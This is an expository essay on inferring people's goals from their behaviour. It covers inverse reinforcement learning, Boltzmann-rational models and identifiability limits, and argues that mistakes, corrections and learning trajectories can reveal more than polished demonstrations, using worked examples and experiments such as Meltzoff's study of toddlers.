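# What mistakes and corrections reveal about goals, compared with polished demonstrations

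## What a flawless performance leaves open about the goal

Goal inference means working out from a person's actions what they are trying to achieve. Economists do this when they estimate what workers value from the jobs they take, and psychologists study how people do it when they read each other's intentions. In machine learning, the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. The fields use different terms but overlap considerably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard econometric model of repeated choice and a standard machine-learning one are mathematically the same. Most of this research starts from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well. But people usually reach that level by making mistakes and correcting them, and an observer with a record of both may learn things about the goal that cannot be learned from the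 finished performance alone.

Maya is waiting for sales figures from a colleague who has been late twice before. She types, "This is the third time. Friday, or I take it to your manager." She deletes it and instead sends, "Could you send the figures by Friday? Tell me if something is in the way." The colleague learns that Maya wants the figures by Friday, but not that she first drafted a threat to go to his manager. He can't tell whether she was patient or was furious and held back.

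Maya's goal is whatever she is trying to bring about, which may differ from what she did and from what she achieved. The email she sent is a polished demonstration, meaning a finished performance or product without its errors and false starts. A keystroke log, including the pauses and the deletion, would be a process trace, a time-ordered record of how the result came about. Deleting the threat was a self-correction, since Maya changed her own text. If a language model had drafted the threat and Maya had deleted it, that would have been a correction, meaning a person's change to what a machine did or was about to do. To reason about goals mathematically, researchers use a reward function as a stand-in. This is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. Using one doesn't require assuming that Maya has such a rule in her head.

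### What the deletion could mean

Suppose the colleague does get the keystroke log. He now knows that Maya wrote a threat and removed it, but not why. She may want to stay on good terms with him. She may not care about his goodwill but think he works more slowly under pressure. Or the threat may have come out angrier than she meant, and she needed a second try to get the tone she had wanted from the start.

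Those readings concern what she wants, what she believes and how skilled she is, and they imply different behavior when circumstances change. If someone convinces Maya that threats work well on this colleague, she will still send the soft version if she wants his goodwill, but she will send the threat if she only wanted speed. A better writer with the same wants and beliefs would have deleted nothing.

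An observer therefore needs a theory of how wants turn into behaviour to infer someone's goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this theory a behavioural model. They point out that a complete model would have to answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so every model in use is wrong somewhere. Inferring goals with a wrong model of how the person chooses or errs is called misspecification.

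In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann studied algorithms that try to learn a person's goals and behavioural model together from the same behaviour. As Skalse and Abate recount, they proved several impossibility theorems showing that an algorithm that looks for the simplest joint explanation will always have degenerate explanations available. The basic problem appears in chess, where someone who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a superb player who wants to lose, and the moves fit both explanations. Researchers therefore make assumptions about either the goals or the behavioural model to infer the other. Work on goals usually assumes something about people's limits, whereas *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes the reward as known and estimates the attentional biases of simulated drivers.

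### Three kinds of mistake

The word "skill" is too broad to distinguish the different ways people make mistakes. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) sort mistakes by the level at which they happen.

- A confused goal: the person for a time pursues something that resembles what they want. Someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" builds "paer".
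- A short-sighted plan: the goal is right, but the person did not think far enough ahead. They walk all the way to the bus stop before turning back for their keys.
- A slip in execution: goal and plan are both fine, and the hand does something else. The person drops a block in the wrong place.

The boundaries are probabilistic. If the person had turned back for the keys after a single step out of the door, an observer might well call it a slip. Alanqary and colleagues turn the scheme into a small program that generates behaviour. At each step, the agent's goal has some chance of getting scrambled, or of returning to the original if it is already scrambled. The agent plans only so far ahead, acts on that partial plan, and plans again when it reaches the end. Occasionally it takes a random action instead of the planned one. The planning method comes from Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020),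 in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, who set a randomly drawn limit on how many situations the agent can examine before it must commit to a plan.

Maya's threat could be any of these kinds of error. If she forgot about the figures for a minute and wrote to win the argument, her goal was confused. If she forgot that she needs the colleague's help next month, she didn't plan far enough ahead. If she pressed send too early, it was a slip. Alanqary and colleagues do not present the scheme as complete. They also list mistaken ideas about how the world works and limits on what a person can do as sources of error that others have modelled.

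*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) is a dataset of people thinking aloud while they play ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules players must discover. Across 144 recorded plays, people made 1,002 attempts that failed to achieve what they intended, and they recovered from 916 of them. On 79 occasions, players said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation of it. On 57 occasions, they had not yet worked out the goal of the level, so an observer who inferred a settled aim from their moves at those moments would have been wrong.

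### From behaviour to goal by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic of goal inference. The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate goal before seeing anything, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would have acted as this one did:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

Rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives the posterior, the observer's new probabilities. People appear to do something similar without the arithmetic. In an experiment in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 participants watched an agent make one move on an arrangement of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was aiming for. In other trials, they saw the starting and final arrangements and judged which first move the agent had made. A computational model of planning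 closely matched their judgements, with a correlation of 0.88.

The difficulty sits in the likelihood. How would a person with a given goal behave, if people are neither perfect nor random? The usual answer is the Boltzmann-rational model, on which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general account of learning rewards from human behaviour. A person picks option c with probability

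P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r is the reward of an option and the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to them. Better options get picked more often, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach someone who always takes the best option. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for this particular formula: it is the least committal assumption (the maximum-entropy distribution) about someone who on average gets within a fixed distance of the best available reward.

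The sum in the denominator can be unreliable because an observer often has to guess which options the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. Maya's sent email doesn't show which options she considered, but the keystroke log at least shows that a threat was one of them.

Engineers use the model with little change. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes software that helps a person steer towards one of several targets. It measures how far each input deviates from the ideal one for each target, and a rationality parameter β sets how heavily a deviation counts against that target. The developers calibrated the goal inference on 1,968 cursor movements whose targets they knew. By contrast, the robot planner in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration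 and Competition* (2026) assumes that people always act rationally, make no mistakes and never change the task, which the paper lists as a limitation to relax.

### How much one email is worth

A small calculation shows what the model does with good choices and bad ones. Say Maya can send a soft email or a threat, and the observer considers two possibilities. Either she slightly prefers the soft email, by 1 unit of reward, or she strongly prefers it, by 3 units. Both seem equally likely beforehand, and β is 1. The formula gives these probabilities:

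| | Sends the soft email | Sends the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Slight preference (1 unit) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Strong preference (3 units) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Maya sends the soft one. The probability that her preference is strong rises from 0.50 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.73), which is about 0.57. The observer has learned almost nothing, because Maya would probably have sent it whether her preference was strong or slight. Had she sent the threat, the probability that her preference is slight would have risen from 0.50 to 0.85, because she would lapse more often with a slight preference than with a strong one.

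Information theory puts a number on the difference. Uncertainty about the goal, or entropy, is −Σ p log₂ p over the candidate goals, and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely goals make one bit of uncertainty, 64 equally likely goals make six. The information in a piece of behaviour is the drop in that uncertainty. The soft email takes the observer from 1 bit to 0.99, so it is worth about 0.01 bits, and the threat would have been worth 0.39. Weighted by how often each would occur, one email from Maya carries about 0.07 bits on average. (A single surprising act can leave an observer less sure than before. Averaged over everything the person might do, and with a correct model, uncertainty never goes up.)

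As β grows without limit, Maya becomes perfect and both versions of her send the soft email every time. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the email carries zero bits about the strength of her preference. It also carries zero bits if she chooses completely at random. Her choice is informative only between these extremes, where she is reliable enough for her choices to depend on the goal but unreliable enough to show how strong her preference is.

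The sum does not cover the case in the keystroke log, where Maya typed the threat and then deleted it. Drafting something is different from choosing it, and deleting it is a separate choice, so an observer would need one likelihood for drafting and another for deleting.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use the same measure of information and find the effect in several kinds of irrationality besides Boltzmann noise. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not speed matters much to them. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they care about speed and stays put if they don't, so only the short-sighted driver's behavior reveals the preference. Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrational agent in small random decision problems, with 64 candidate reward functions each. For seven of the eight, at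 least one degree of irrationality let an observer infer the reward better than from a rational agent, given enough data.

That result depends on a strong assumption, that the observer knew exactly how the agent was irrational. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat systematically biased agents as merely noisy, the inferences could be worse than the prior, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. The agents were also simulated, because nobody has a real person's true reward function to check against.

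Alanqary and colleagues give examples of such a misreading. When their agent has built "paer", the Boltzmann model rates "reap" a likelier goal than "pear", because "reap" is fewer moves away. In a maze puzzle, an agent after a red gem uses up a key on the first of two doors and permanently locks itself out. At exactly that moment, the Boltzmann model lowers its estimate for the red gem and shifts towards a yellow gem that needs no key. The model allows for slips but not for bad plans, so it treats a bad plan as evidence for some other goal. It did much better with planning errors that took only a move or two to undo, since it could treat those as slips. Seeing more of the record does not help an observer whose picture of human error is too simple, and it can make the observer's inferences worse.

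### The best of three cafés

Someone who has lived in a town for years goes to the same café every morning. There are three. If they know the cafés well and choose without error, an observer can conclude that café A is at least as good for them as B and at least as good as C. That is all. Values of 10, 9 and 9 fit the behaviour, and so do 10, 9 and −50. Another thousand mornings at A would add nothing. (Someone who went to A in order to show a visitor the way would be a different case, since people demonstrate differently when they mean to teach.)

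If A closes, a friend who wants to suggest a replacement needs to know how B and C compare, but a flawless record of visits to A doesn't show this. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, note that the ambiguity is especially severe in simple repeated choices like this, where choosing the best option shows only that the others are worse.

In tasks with many steps, too, a flawless performance is consistent with many goals. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to characterise every reward function for which a given way of behaving is optimal. This set is infinite, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes the reward function that gives zero to everything, under which all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for picking a reward function that makes the observed behaviour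 stand out as much as possible from the alternatives. This yields a usable answer, but the choice comes from the heuristics, since the person's behaviour does not favour one reward function in the set over another.

Flawless demonstrations lack identifiability, meaning that no amount of them could single out one reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ranked data sources by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. Optimal behaviour left more ambiguity than almost any other source. They also found that noisy comparisons between two courses of action narrow down the reward more than noiseless ones. Maya's table shows why. If she sends the soft email 73 times in 100, the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, which is the size of her preference when β is 1. If she never erred,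 her choices would reveal the order of her preferences but not how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result requires unlimited data and depends heavily on people erring exactly as the Boltzmann formula prescribes.

Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of ambiguity about the goal are harmless if the aim is to reproduce the behaviour in the same surroundings, since any reward function that fits the behaviour leads to much the same conduct. As long as café A stays open, the friend's ignorance about B and C does no harm. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that when actions have different effects in a new setting, what the observer saw in the old setting may place essentially no constraint on the reward learned for the new one (the proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads). A flawless performance is much more useful for copying the behaviour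 than for understanding its goal.

Nor do errors remove all of the ambiguity. Kang sets out what remains even when an observer has unlimited data from a noisily rational person. Take any reward function r and any function Φ that attaches a bonus to each situation s. The altered reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

produces exactly the same behaviour, where a is the action, s′ the situation that follows, E the average over what may follow, and γ the discount on the future. Each situation pays a bonus and each step charges for the next one, so over a whole course of action the extra terms cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the person started. An observer could thus establish that Maya prefers the soft email, and by how much, and still not know whether she likes being kind or likes what kindness gets her later. Economists settle the matter by assumption: they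 declare the reward of one action in each situation known in advance. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing the same goal at work in sufficiently different environments can narrow it down too.

All of this concerns people who have finished learning. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) asked researchers in artificial intelligence whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". A newcomer to the town, for example, tries all three cafés, and how soon they stop going to C may depend on how bad it is.

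## What a change of behaviour adds

The newcomer's record contains reactions, unlike the regular's. The regular goes to café A and will go there again tomorrow. The newcomer gets a burnt coffee at C, tries it once more and then stays away, and an observer can ask which tastes would lead someone to react that way. Most methods for inferring goals can't use these reactions because they assume the person is stationary, meaning they act with the same probabilities whenever the same situation comes up, whatever has happened to them in between. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, dropped that assumption and found, to their surprise, that an observer can sometimes learn more from a beginner than from an expert.

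### Apples, bananas and a faulty machine

Their simplest example works like a vending machine with two buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but each gives the other fruit with probability ε. Maya likes one fruit and dislikes the other. An observer starts with an even prior over which one she likes, then sees which button she presses and which fruit she gets. For a numerical example, suppose the fruit she likes is worth +1 to her and the other −1, and she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2.

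Suppose first that Maya has used the machine for a year and knows ε. If she likes apples, button A is worth (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε to her on average, and button B is worth the same amount with a minus sign. So

P(presses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 × (1 − 2ε)))

With a reliable machine (ε = 0), this comes to 0.98, so a single press almost settles which fruit she likes. At ε = 0.5, the two buttons do the same thing, so she presses each half the time whatever her taste, and even a thousand presses would leave the observer at 0.50.

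Now suppose it is her first day. She has no expectations about either button, so her estimated value for both is zero and her first press is random. If she presses A and an apple drops, she moves her estimate for A halfway from zero towards the apple's value to her (a learning step of 1/2), to +1/2 if she likes apples and −1/2 if she doesn't. Her estimate for B stays at zero. An apple lover then presses A again with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 1/2)) = 0.73, and a banana lover does so with probability 0.27. The observer's probability that she likes apples therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.73 if she presses A again, and falls to 0.27 if she switches to B.

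The second calculation does not include the fault rate ε, because Maya is reacting to a fruit that she and the observer have both seen. The table shows how sure the observer becomes of the taste her behaviour suggests.

| Chance of the wrong fruit (ε) | After one press by an expert | After one reaction by a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.375 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
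| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

(The beginner has pressed twice by this point. If the expert gets two presses as well, the beginner only becomes the more informative of the two once ε passes about 0.41.)

At ε = 0.5 the buttons are identical, so the beginner gains nothing by switching. She switches because she has drawn a false conclusion from one piece of fruit, but the switch still reveals her taste. The expert knows the buttons are identical, so the expert's choices no longer reveal anything. To infer the beginner's taste from her switch, the observer must know that she started without expectations and that she adjusts them towards what she gets.

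### Beginners in larger worlds

Giles and Chan then simulated agents on a five-by-five grid with one hole and two reward cells. Each reward cell could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes 25 possible goals, and agents sometimes slid sideways when they moved. The beginners used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates how well each action turns out and updates the estimate with experience. The beginner could be more informative than the expert when β was 2, but the expert was more informative when β was 10.

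On slippery ground, an expert's route again revealed less as agents slid more often, while the Q-learning beginner seemed to reveal more. Giles and Chan suspect this is partly because the beginner took longer to settle and so changed course more often. They also tried a beginner that judges each action by everything that followed it. Most of what it revealed came early, when it had few past experiences and the observer could more easily tell which of them had caused a change in its behaviour.

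They also generated small decision problems at random, each with 16 possible goals. The observer learned more from a single run by an expert than from a single run by a beginner, but over a series of runs the observer learned more from the beginner, usually within the first 30. The expert's runs repeatedly give good evidence about the best course of action, while the beginner's give weaker evidence about many questions, because each change of behaviour shows how the beginner judged something that had just happened.

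Observing a beginner can even resolve an ambiguity that no amount of data from a settled person removes. Giles and Chan constructed four reward functions under which a settled agent behaves identically, much like the bonuses in Kang's equation that cancel out over time. After 500 runs, the observer of the settled agent knew no more than at the start, while the observer of a beginner with β = 5 was practically certain of the right reward function. This is probably because the beginner's estimates all start at zero, so it first credits a bonus that belongs to a whole situation to whichever action it happened to try, and is drawn back to that action until it has tried the others. An observer who was wrong about the starting estimates would misinterpret this behaviour.

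### Choices without their outcomes

In all these simulations, the observer sees what the learner gets. Often an observer sees only the choices: a neighbour may know which café the newcomer walks into each morning and have no idea how the coffee was. Guo and colleagues call this the inverse bandit problem, after the "bandit" problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each option has an average reward between 0 and 1, the learner tries options and sees the payouts, and the observer has to estimate the averages from the sequence of choices. (The observer also knows how good the best option is, since adding the same amount to every reward would change nothing in the behaviour.)

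They first prove a limit. For any option other than the best, no method can guarantee an average error smaller than

(1/16) × min(1, 1/√n)

where n is the expected number of times that the learner tries the option. If the newcomer tries café C 4 times, the floor is 1/32, or about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. With 400 tries it is 1/320, or about 0.003. A hundred times as many visits lower the floor only tenfold. If the person never goes to C at all, the floor stays at 1/16 however long the record gets, which is the position of someone watching a regular at café A. Strictly, the theorem says that for any set of options with middling values there is another set so similar that every method must err by at least this much on one of the two. It holds even for an observer who knows exactly how the learner learns.

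Some learners make it impossible to reach the floor. A newcomer might choose a café at random each day for two months, then always go to the one with the best average. This is a reasonable strategy, and over a long stay it wastes only a small share of the visits. But the random choices don't depend on the coffee, so they reveal nothing about how good the cafés are, and the final choice reveals only which one had the best average. An observer learns how much worse the others are only if the learner's exploration responds to results.

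A more responsive newcomer visits the cafés in rotation, keeps an average for each, and drops one when its average falls too far below the best. In the version that Guo and colleagues analyse, "too far" means by more than

2 × √(2 × ln T / t)

where T is the total number of visits planned and t the number of visits to each café so far. The margin starts wide and narrows as evidence comes in, so a café that goes early must be much worse than the best. At the moment when the newcomer drops a café, its shortfall has only just crossed the margin, so the observer can take the margin as an estimate of the shortfall. With T = 10,000, a café that disappears from the record after 100 visits is about 0.86 worse than the best one, and a café that lasts for 400 visits is about 0.43 worse. An observer who doesn't know the constants in the formula can still say that the first falls short by twice as much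 as the second.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this method shrinks almost as fast as if the observer had tasted every coffee and averaged the results. A similar procedure works for learners who phase options out gradually. The informative part of the record is the time of the last visit. If the observer knows only that the learner is efficient and relies on how often the learner chose each option, the error may not shrink at all as the record grows.

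With two options, the observer's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the learner's regret, which is the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. An observer therefore learns most from the learners who lose the most reward. Learners drop the worst options soonest, so the values of those options are the hardest to estimate. In simulations with four options, the estimates were poorest for the options furthest below the best.

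Guo and colleagues also tested the idea on fast-charging protocols for batteries, using lifetimes fitted to a mix of laboratory data and physical simulation. They could estimate how long batteries would last under each of 20 protocols using only the order in which a search algorithm had tried them, and longer records gave better estimates. The observer in that test knew the algorithm's rules. A person who buys coffee once a day would need 27 years to make 10,000 visits and would not follow a formula. Guo and colleagues leave learners who choose partly at random, as people do, for later work.

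### Learners who get worse before they get better

Human learning also goes backwards at times. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues (2019) assumes that each version of the learner's behaviour improves on the last. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the learner is trying to move in the right direction. They describe a learner's habits at any moment by a list of numbers, and each lesson changes the list:

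new habits = old habits + step size × direction of steepest improvement

The direction in which a learner's habits change depends on what the learner values. The observer therefore estimates those habits before and after a lesson, works out the direction in which each possible goal would have changed them, and picks the goal that best matches the actual change. The method still applies if the learner changes too much and performs worse than before, because it depends on the direction of the change, not on whether performance improved.

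In their test, the grid had five areas worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0 to the learner. The observer recovered those values from a single learning step when it had enough data on the learner's behaviour, but needed several steps when it had less. The method also worked on learners that did not follow the assumed rule, including a Q-learner. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of the four types of learner and needed more steps on two others.

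Ramponi and colleagues also point out that someone learning to drive a racing circuit ends up in many positions, some of them dangerous, and an observer sees how they respond. An expert never goes near those positions, so the expert's laps contain little evidence about what the driver wants to avoid.

The most general treatment so far is *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which considers two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner's average loss against the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, while the other kind gradually settles into Boltzmann-rational choice. For each kind, the paper either proves guarantees for particular inference methods or shows that no guarantee is possible. The newcomer with the hat is also a no-regret learner, so knowing only that someone ends up doing well is not always enough to learn how much they value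 what they left behind.

### Errors that never go away

Some errors persist after learning stops, and they can be informative for much the same reason. In the driving example from Chan and colleagues, the observer learned more when the driver was more short-sighted. The driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, so two bits would have identified the right one. A driver who planned three steps ahead gave the observer about one bit, compared with 0.8 bits at five steps and less than 0.01 at seven. With more foresight, the driver behaved more similarly under all four sets of preferences.

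The same thing happened on a grid with a large reward on the far side of a hole and a smaller one nearby. A far-sighted agent always takes the detour to the large reward, so the observer never learns whether the small one has any value. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it has any value. The observer can learn from an error when someone with different goals would not have made it.

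Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments, fully rational behaviour is the same for every goal and so carries no information, while some irrational behaviour identifies the goal exactly. That proof uses a form of irrationality invented for the purpose, but they prove a similar result for ordinary Boltzmann noise. In the random decision problems, only one bias was never more informative than rational behaviour. It was modelled on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses can weigh more heavily than gains.

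Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers might train people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but did not test the idea. The training would also fail if people overdid the short-sightedness or forgot to act that way, because the robot would then misinterpret their errors.

### When the observer misjudges the person

Giles and Chan measured how much such a mistake hinders an observer. On their grid with 25 possible goals, an observer who knows nothing gives the true goal a probability of 4%. After watching a beginner 181 times while believing it was an expert, the observer gave the true goal a probability barely above 4%. The observer did no better when it mistook an expert for a beginner. The beginner's first runs misled the observer most, and later ones misled it less as the beginner came to resemble the expert the observer expected.

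That gives researchers a reason to let people practise before recording them, as they commonly do. But the recordings then omit the practice, from which a better-informed observer could have learned a good deal.

The observer does not have to get every detail right. Giles and Chan varied, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the beginner judged an action by its actual result rather than the result it expected. When the true value was 0.5 and the observer assumed anything from 0 to 0.8, the observer still gave the true goal a probability of at least 20%. Chan and colleagues similarly found that, in many cases, an observer who knew the type of an agent's bias but was wrong about its strength still did much better than one who treated the agent as merely noisy.

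A change of behaviour can confuse an observer who has the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. They compute what an observer would conclude each day if it assumed that she plans rationally apart from some random noise. After six days, the observer is very confident that the finished paper is worth less to her than the effort. When she writes it on the ninth day, the estimate jumps back almost to where it started. A rational planner would have worked on the first day or never, so the observer can only conclude that her choices were mostly noise, and it has learned almost nothing from nine days of evidence. If the observer allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which immediate costs and rewards count for much more than later ones, it never becomes confident that she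 doesn't care about the paper.

Even then, the observer may not learn enough to help her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of people who discount in this way generally reveals too little about their rewards for an observer to work out what would be best for them.

False beliefs can also mislead an observer. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. In the same way, an observer who overlooks forgetfulness will conclude that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it. To learn from a change of behaviour, an observer has to follow the same person, but Steinhardt and Evans note that most available data consist of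 snapshots of many different people. If support for a candidate rises by 2 points between two polls of different voters, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% left.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging result and one more encouraging one about how accurate the observer's model of the person has to be. The discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, the observer can infer a badly wrong goal even if the person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. However, the proof requires the person to depart from the model at precisely the actions the observer happens to record, which is unlikely to occur by accident.

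The better answer requires an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, as an outcome becomes more valuable to someone, an action that has fallen out of favour with them does not come back into favour. Hong and colleagues then prove that

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

where c measures how sharply the person's behaviour distinguishes between goals. So improving the model lowers the limit on the error in proportion. They admit that the assumption fails in some simple navigation tasks, and they set aside the question of whether the data could identify the goal at all. The result is compatible with Giles and Chan's finding, because taking a beginner for an expert is a large error in the model, and the bound then allows a large error in the goal.

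Hong and colleagues also used data from people, which is rare in this research. Ten participants played *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft down to a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The experimenters had placed the pad themselves, so they could check the answer. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer whose model assumed near-perfect piloting inferred the wrong location. As Hong and colleagues gradually shifted the model towards how the players really flew, the error shrank, and small mistakes in the model never caused large errors in the inferred location.

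### Could Maya want the opposite?

An argument by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) threatens all of this. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they claim that even an observer who could predict everything a person will do in every situation could not tell what the person wants without assuming something about how the person errs.

They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all the reasoning, bias and clumsiness that turn wants into behaviour π. The observer knows π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. But every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Maya's button presses are therefore compatible with some strange explanations.

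- She wants nothing, and pressing buttons in this way is just what she does.
- She wants to make exactly the presses she makes, each for its own sake, and never errs.
- She would rather do anything else, and picks the worst action every time.

Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another that fits equally well, as with the chess player who loses every game. In the fruit example, Maya got an apple and pressed A again, which raised the observer's probability that she likes apples to 0.73. If she instead disliked apples and learned backwards, so that each disappointment raised her estimate of the button, she would also press A again with probability 0.73 and would match the apple lover on every later press. The observer favoured the explanation that she likes apples only because it assumed from the beginning that people usually go back to what they liked.

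So watching someone learn does not get around the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework covers learning, because the description of a person's situation can include their whole history. The newcomer gave up on C after two burnt coffees, and that is then one more piece of behaviour to explain.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, an observer can't rule out the strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Any explanation that fits has to generate the behaviour, so it can hardly be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The strange explanations add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, so the sensible one and its opposite are about equally simple.

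The sensible explanation is probably long, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one well-known experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of this difference and the reason for it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the earlier steps of their argument, but they present this last step as a conjecture and argue for it informally.

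The argument has a weakness, which they point out. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed to favour the sensible explanation, that explanation would be the shortest. They reply that the few operations that build the strange explanations are short in any reasonable language, but what counts as a reasonable language is an open question.

More varied data helps with the ambiguity that perfect behaviour leaves, but not when the link between wants and behaviour is unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a proof that data from sufficiently different environments can yield a reward function that carries over to new ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes algorithms that choose the environments in which an expert should demonstrate, to minimise the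 number of demonstrations needed. Both results assume the link is known. Without that assumption, varied data can't distinguish a person from someone who wants the opposite and plans in reverse, because the two act the same in every environment.

The practical response is to make a weak assumption. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. They keep every reward function under which everyone's shortfall stays within the limit. The method needs no model of noise or bias, and adding another demonstrator can only narrow the set of reward functions.

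The first test used a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each of 20 simulated demonstrators knew one shortcut and ignored the rest. None of them performed the task well. Under the reward that the new method inferred from one demonstrator, the truly best behaviour scored 0.389 below the maximum. With all 20 demonstrators, that gap fell to 0.043. With a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, the gap barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated what most demonstrators did most of the time as evidence of what they valued. In a second test, each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools and made faulty calls to the others. A language model trained on their answers with the new method rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method.

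Kim and colleagues' guarantees require that no limit is so strict that it excludes the true goal. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. The limit is an assumption about how badly people err, and Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer cannot do without this kind of assumption. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2019) met the same need when they tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, which they concluded is difficult without prior knowledge.

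Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will suffice. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which wants, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable. People evidently make such assumptions, since they judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, although the theorem applies to them as much as to any algorithm. They must therefore share ideas about what others are likely to want and how others tend to go wrong, and they cannot have learned all of those ideas from watching behaviour.

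## How people infer goals from failed and repaired attempts

At 18 months, children can already infer a person's goal from failed attempts. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995), toddlers watched an adult repeatedly fail at a simple task with a toy, then got the toy themselves. Most of them did what the adult had been trying to do, although they had never seen anyone do it.

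### Five toys and an adult who keeps missing

Meltzoff built five toys in his laboratory so that no child could have seen them before. They were a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, a box with a buzzer and a stick for pressing its button, a loop to hang on a prong, a string of beads to drop into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg. He divided 40 children into four groups of ten. One group saw an adult complete each act three times. Another saw the adult try and fail three times. For example, the adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. A third group saw the adult handle the toys for just as long without doing or attempting the acts. The fourth got the toys with no demonstration. The adult never mentioned the task or looked disappointed. Each child had 20 seconds with each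 toy.

Children who had seen the failures produced the intended act in 80% of trials, and children who had seen it completed did so in 76%. The rates were 20% for children who had only seen the toys handled and 24% for those who had seen no demonstration. The difference between 80% and 76% is two trials out of 50, so failed attempts taught the children about as much as successes did, and the experiment gives no reason to think they taught more. The plastic square was the hardest toy for both groups because 18-month-olds have trouble fitting a hole over a peg. Their failures with it reflect limited dexterity and don't show whether they understood the goal.

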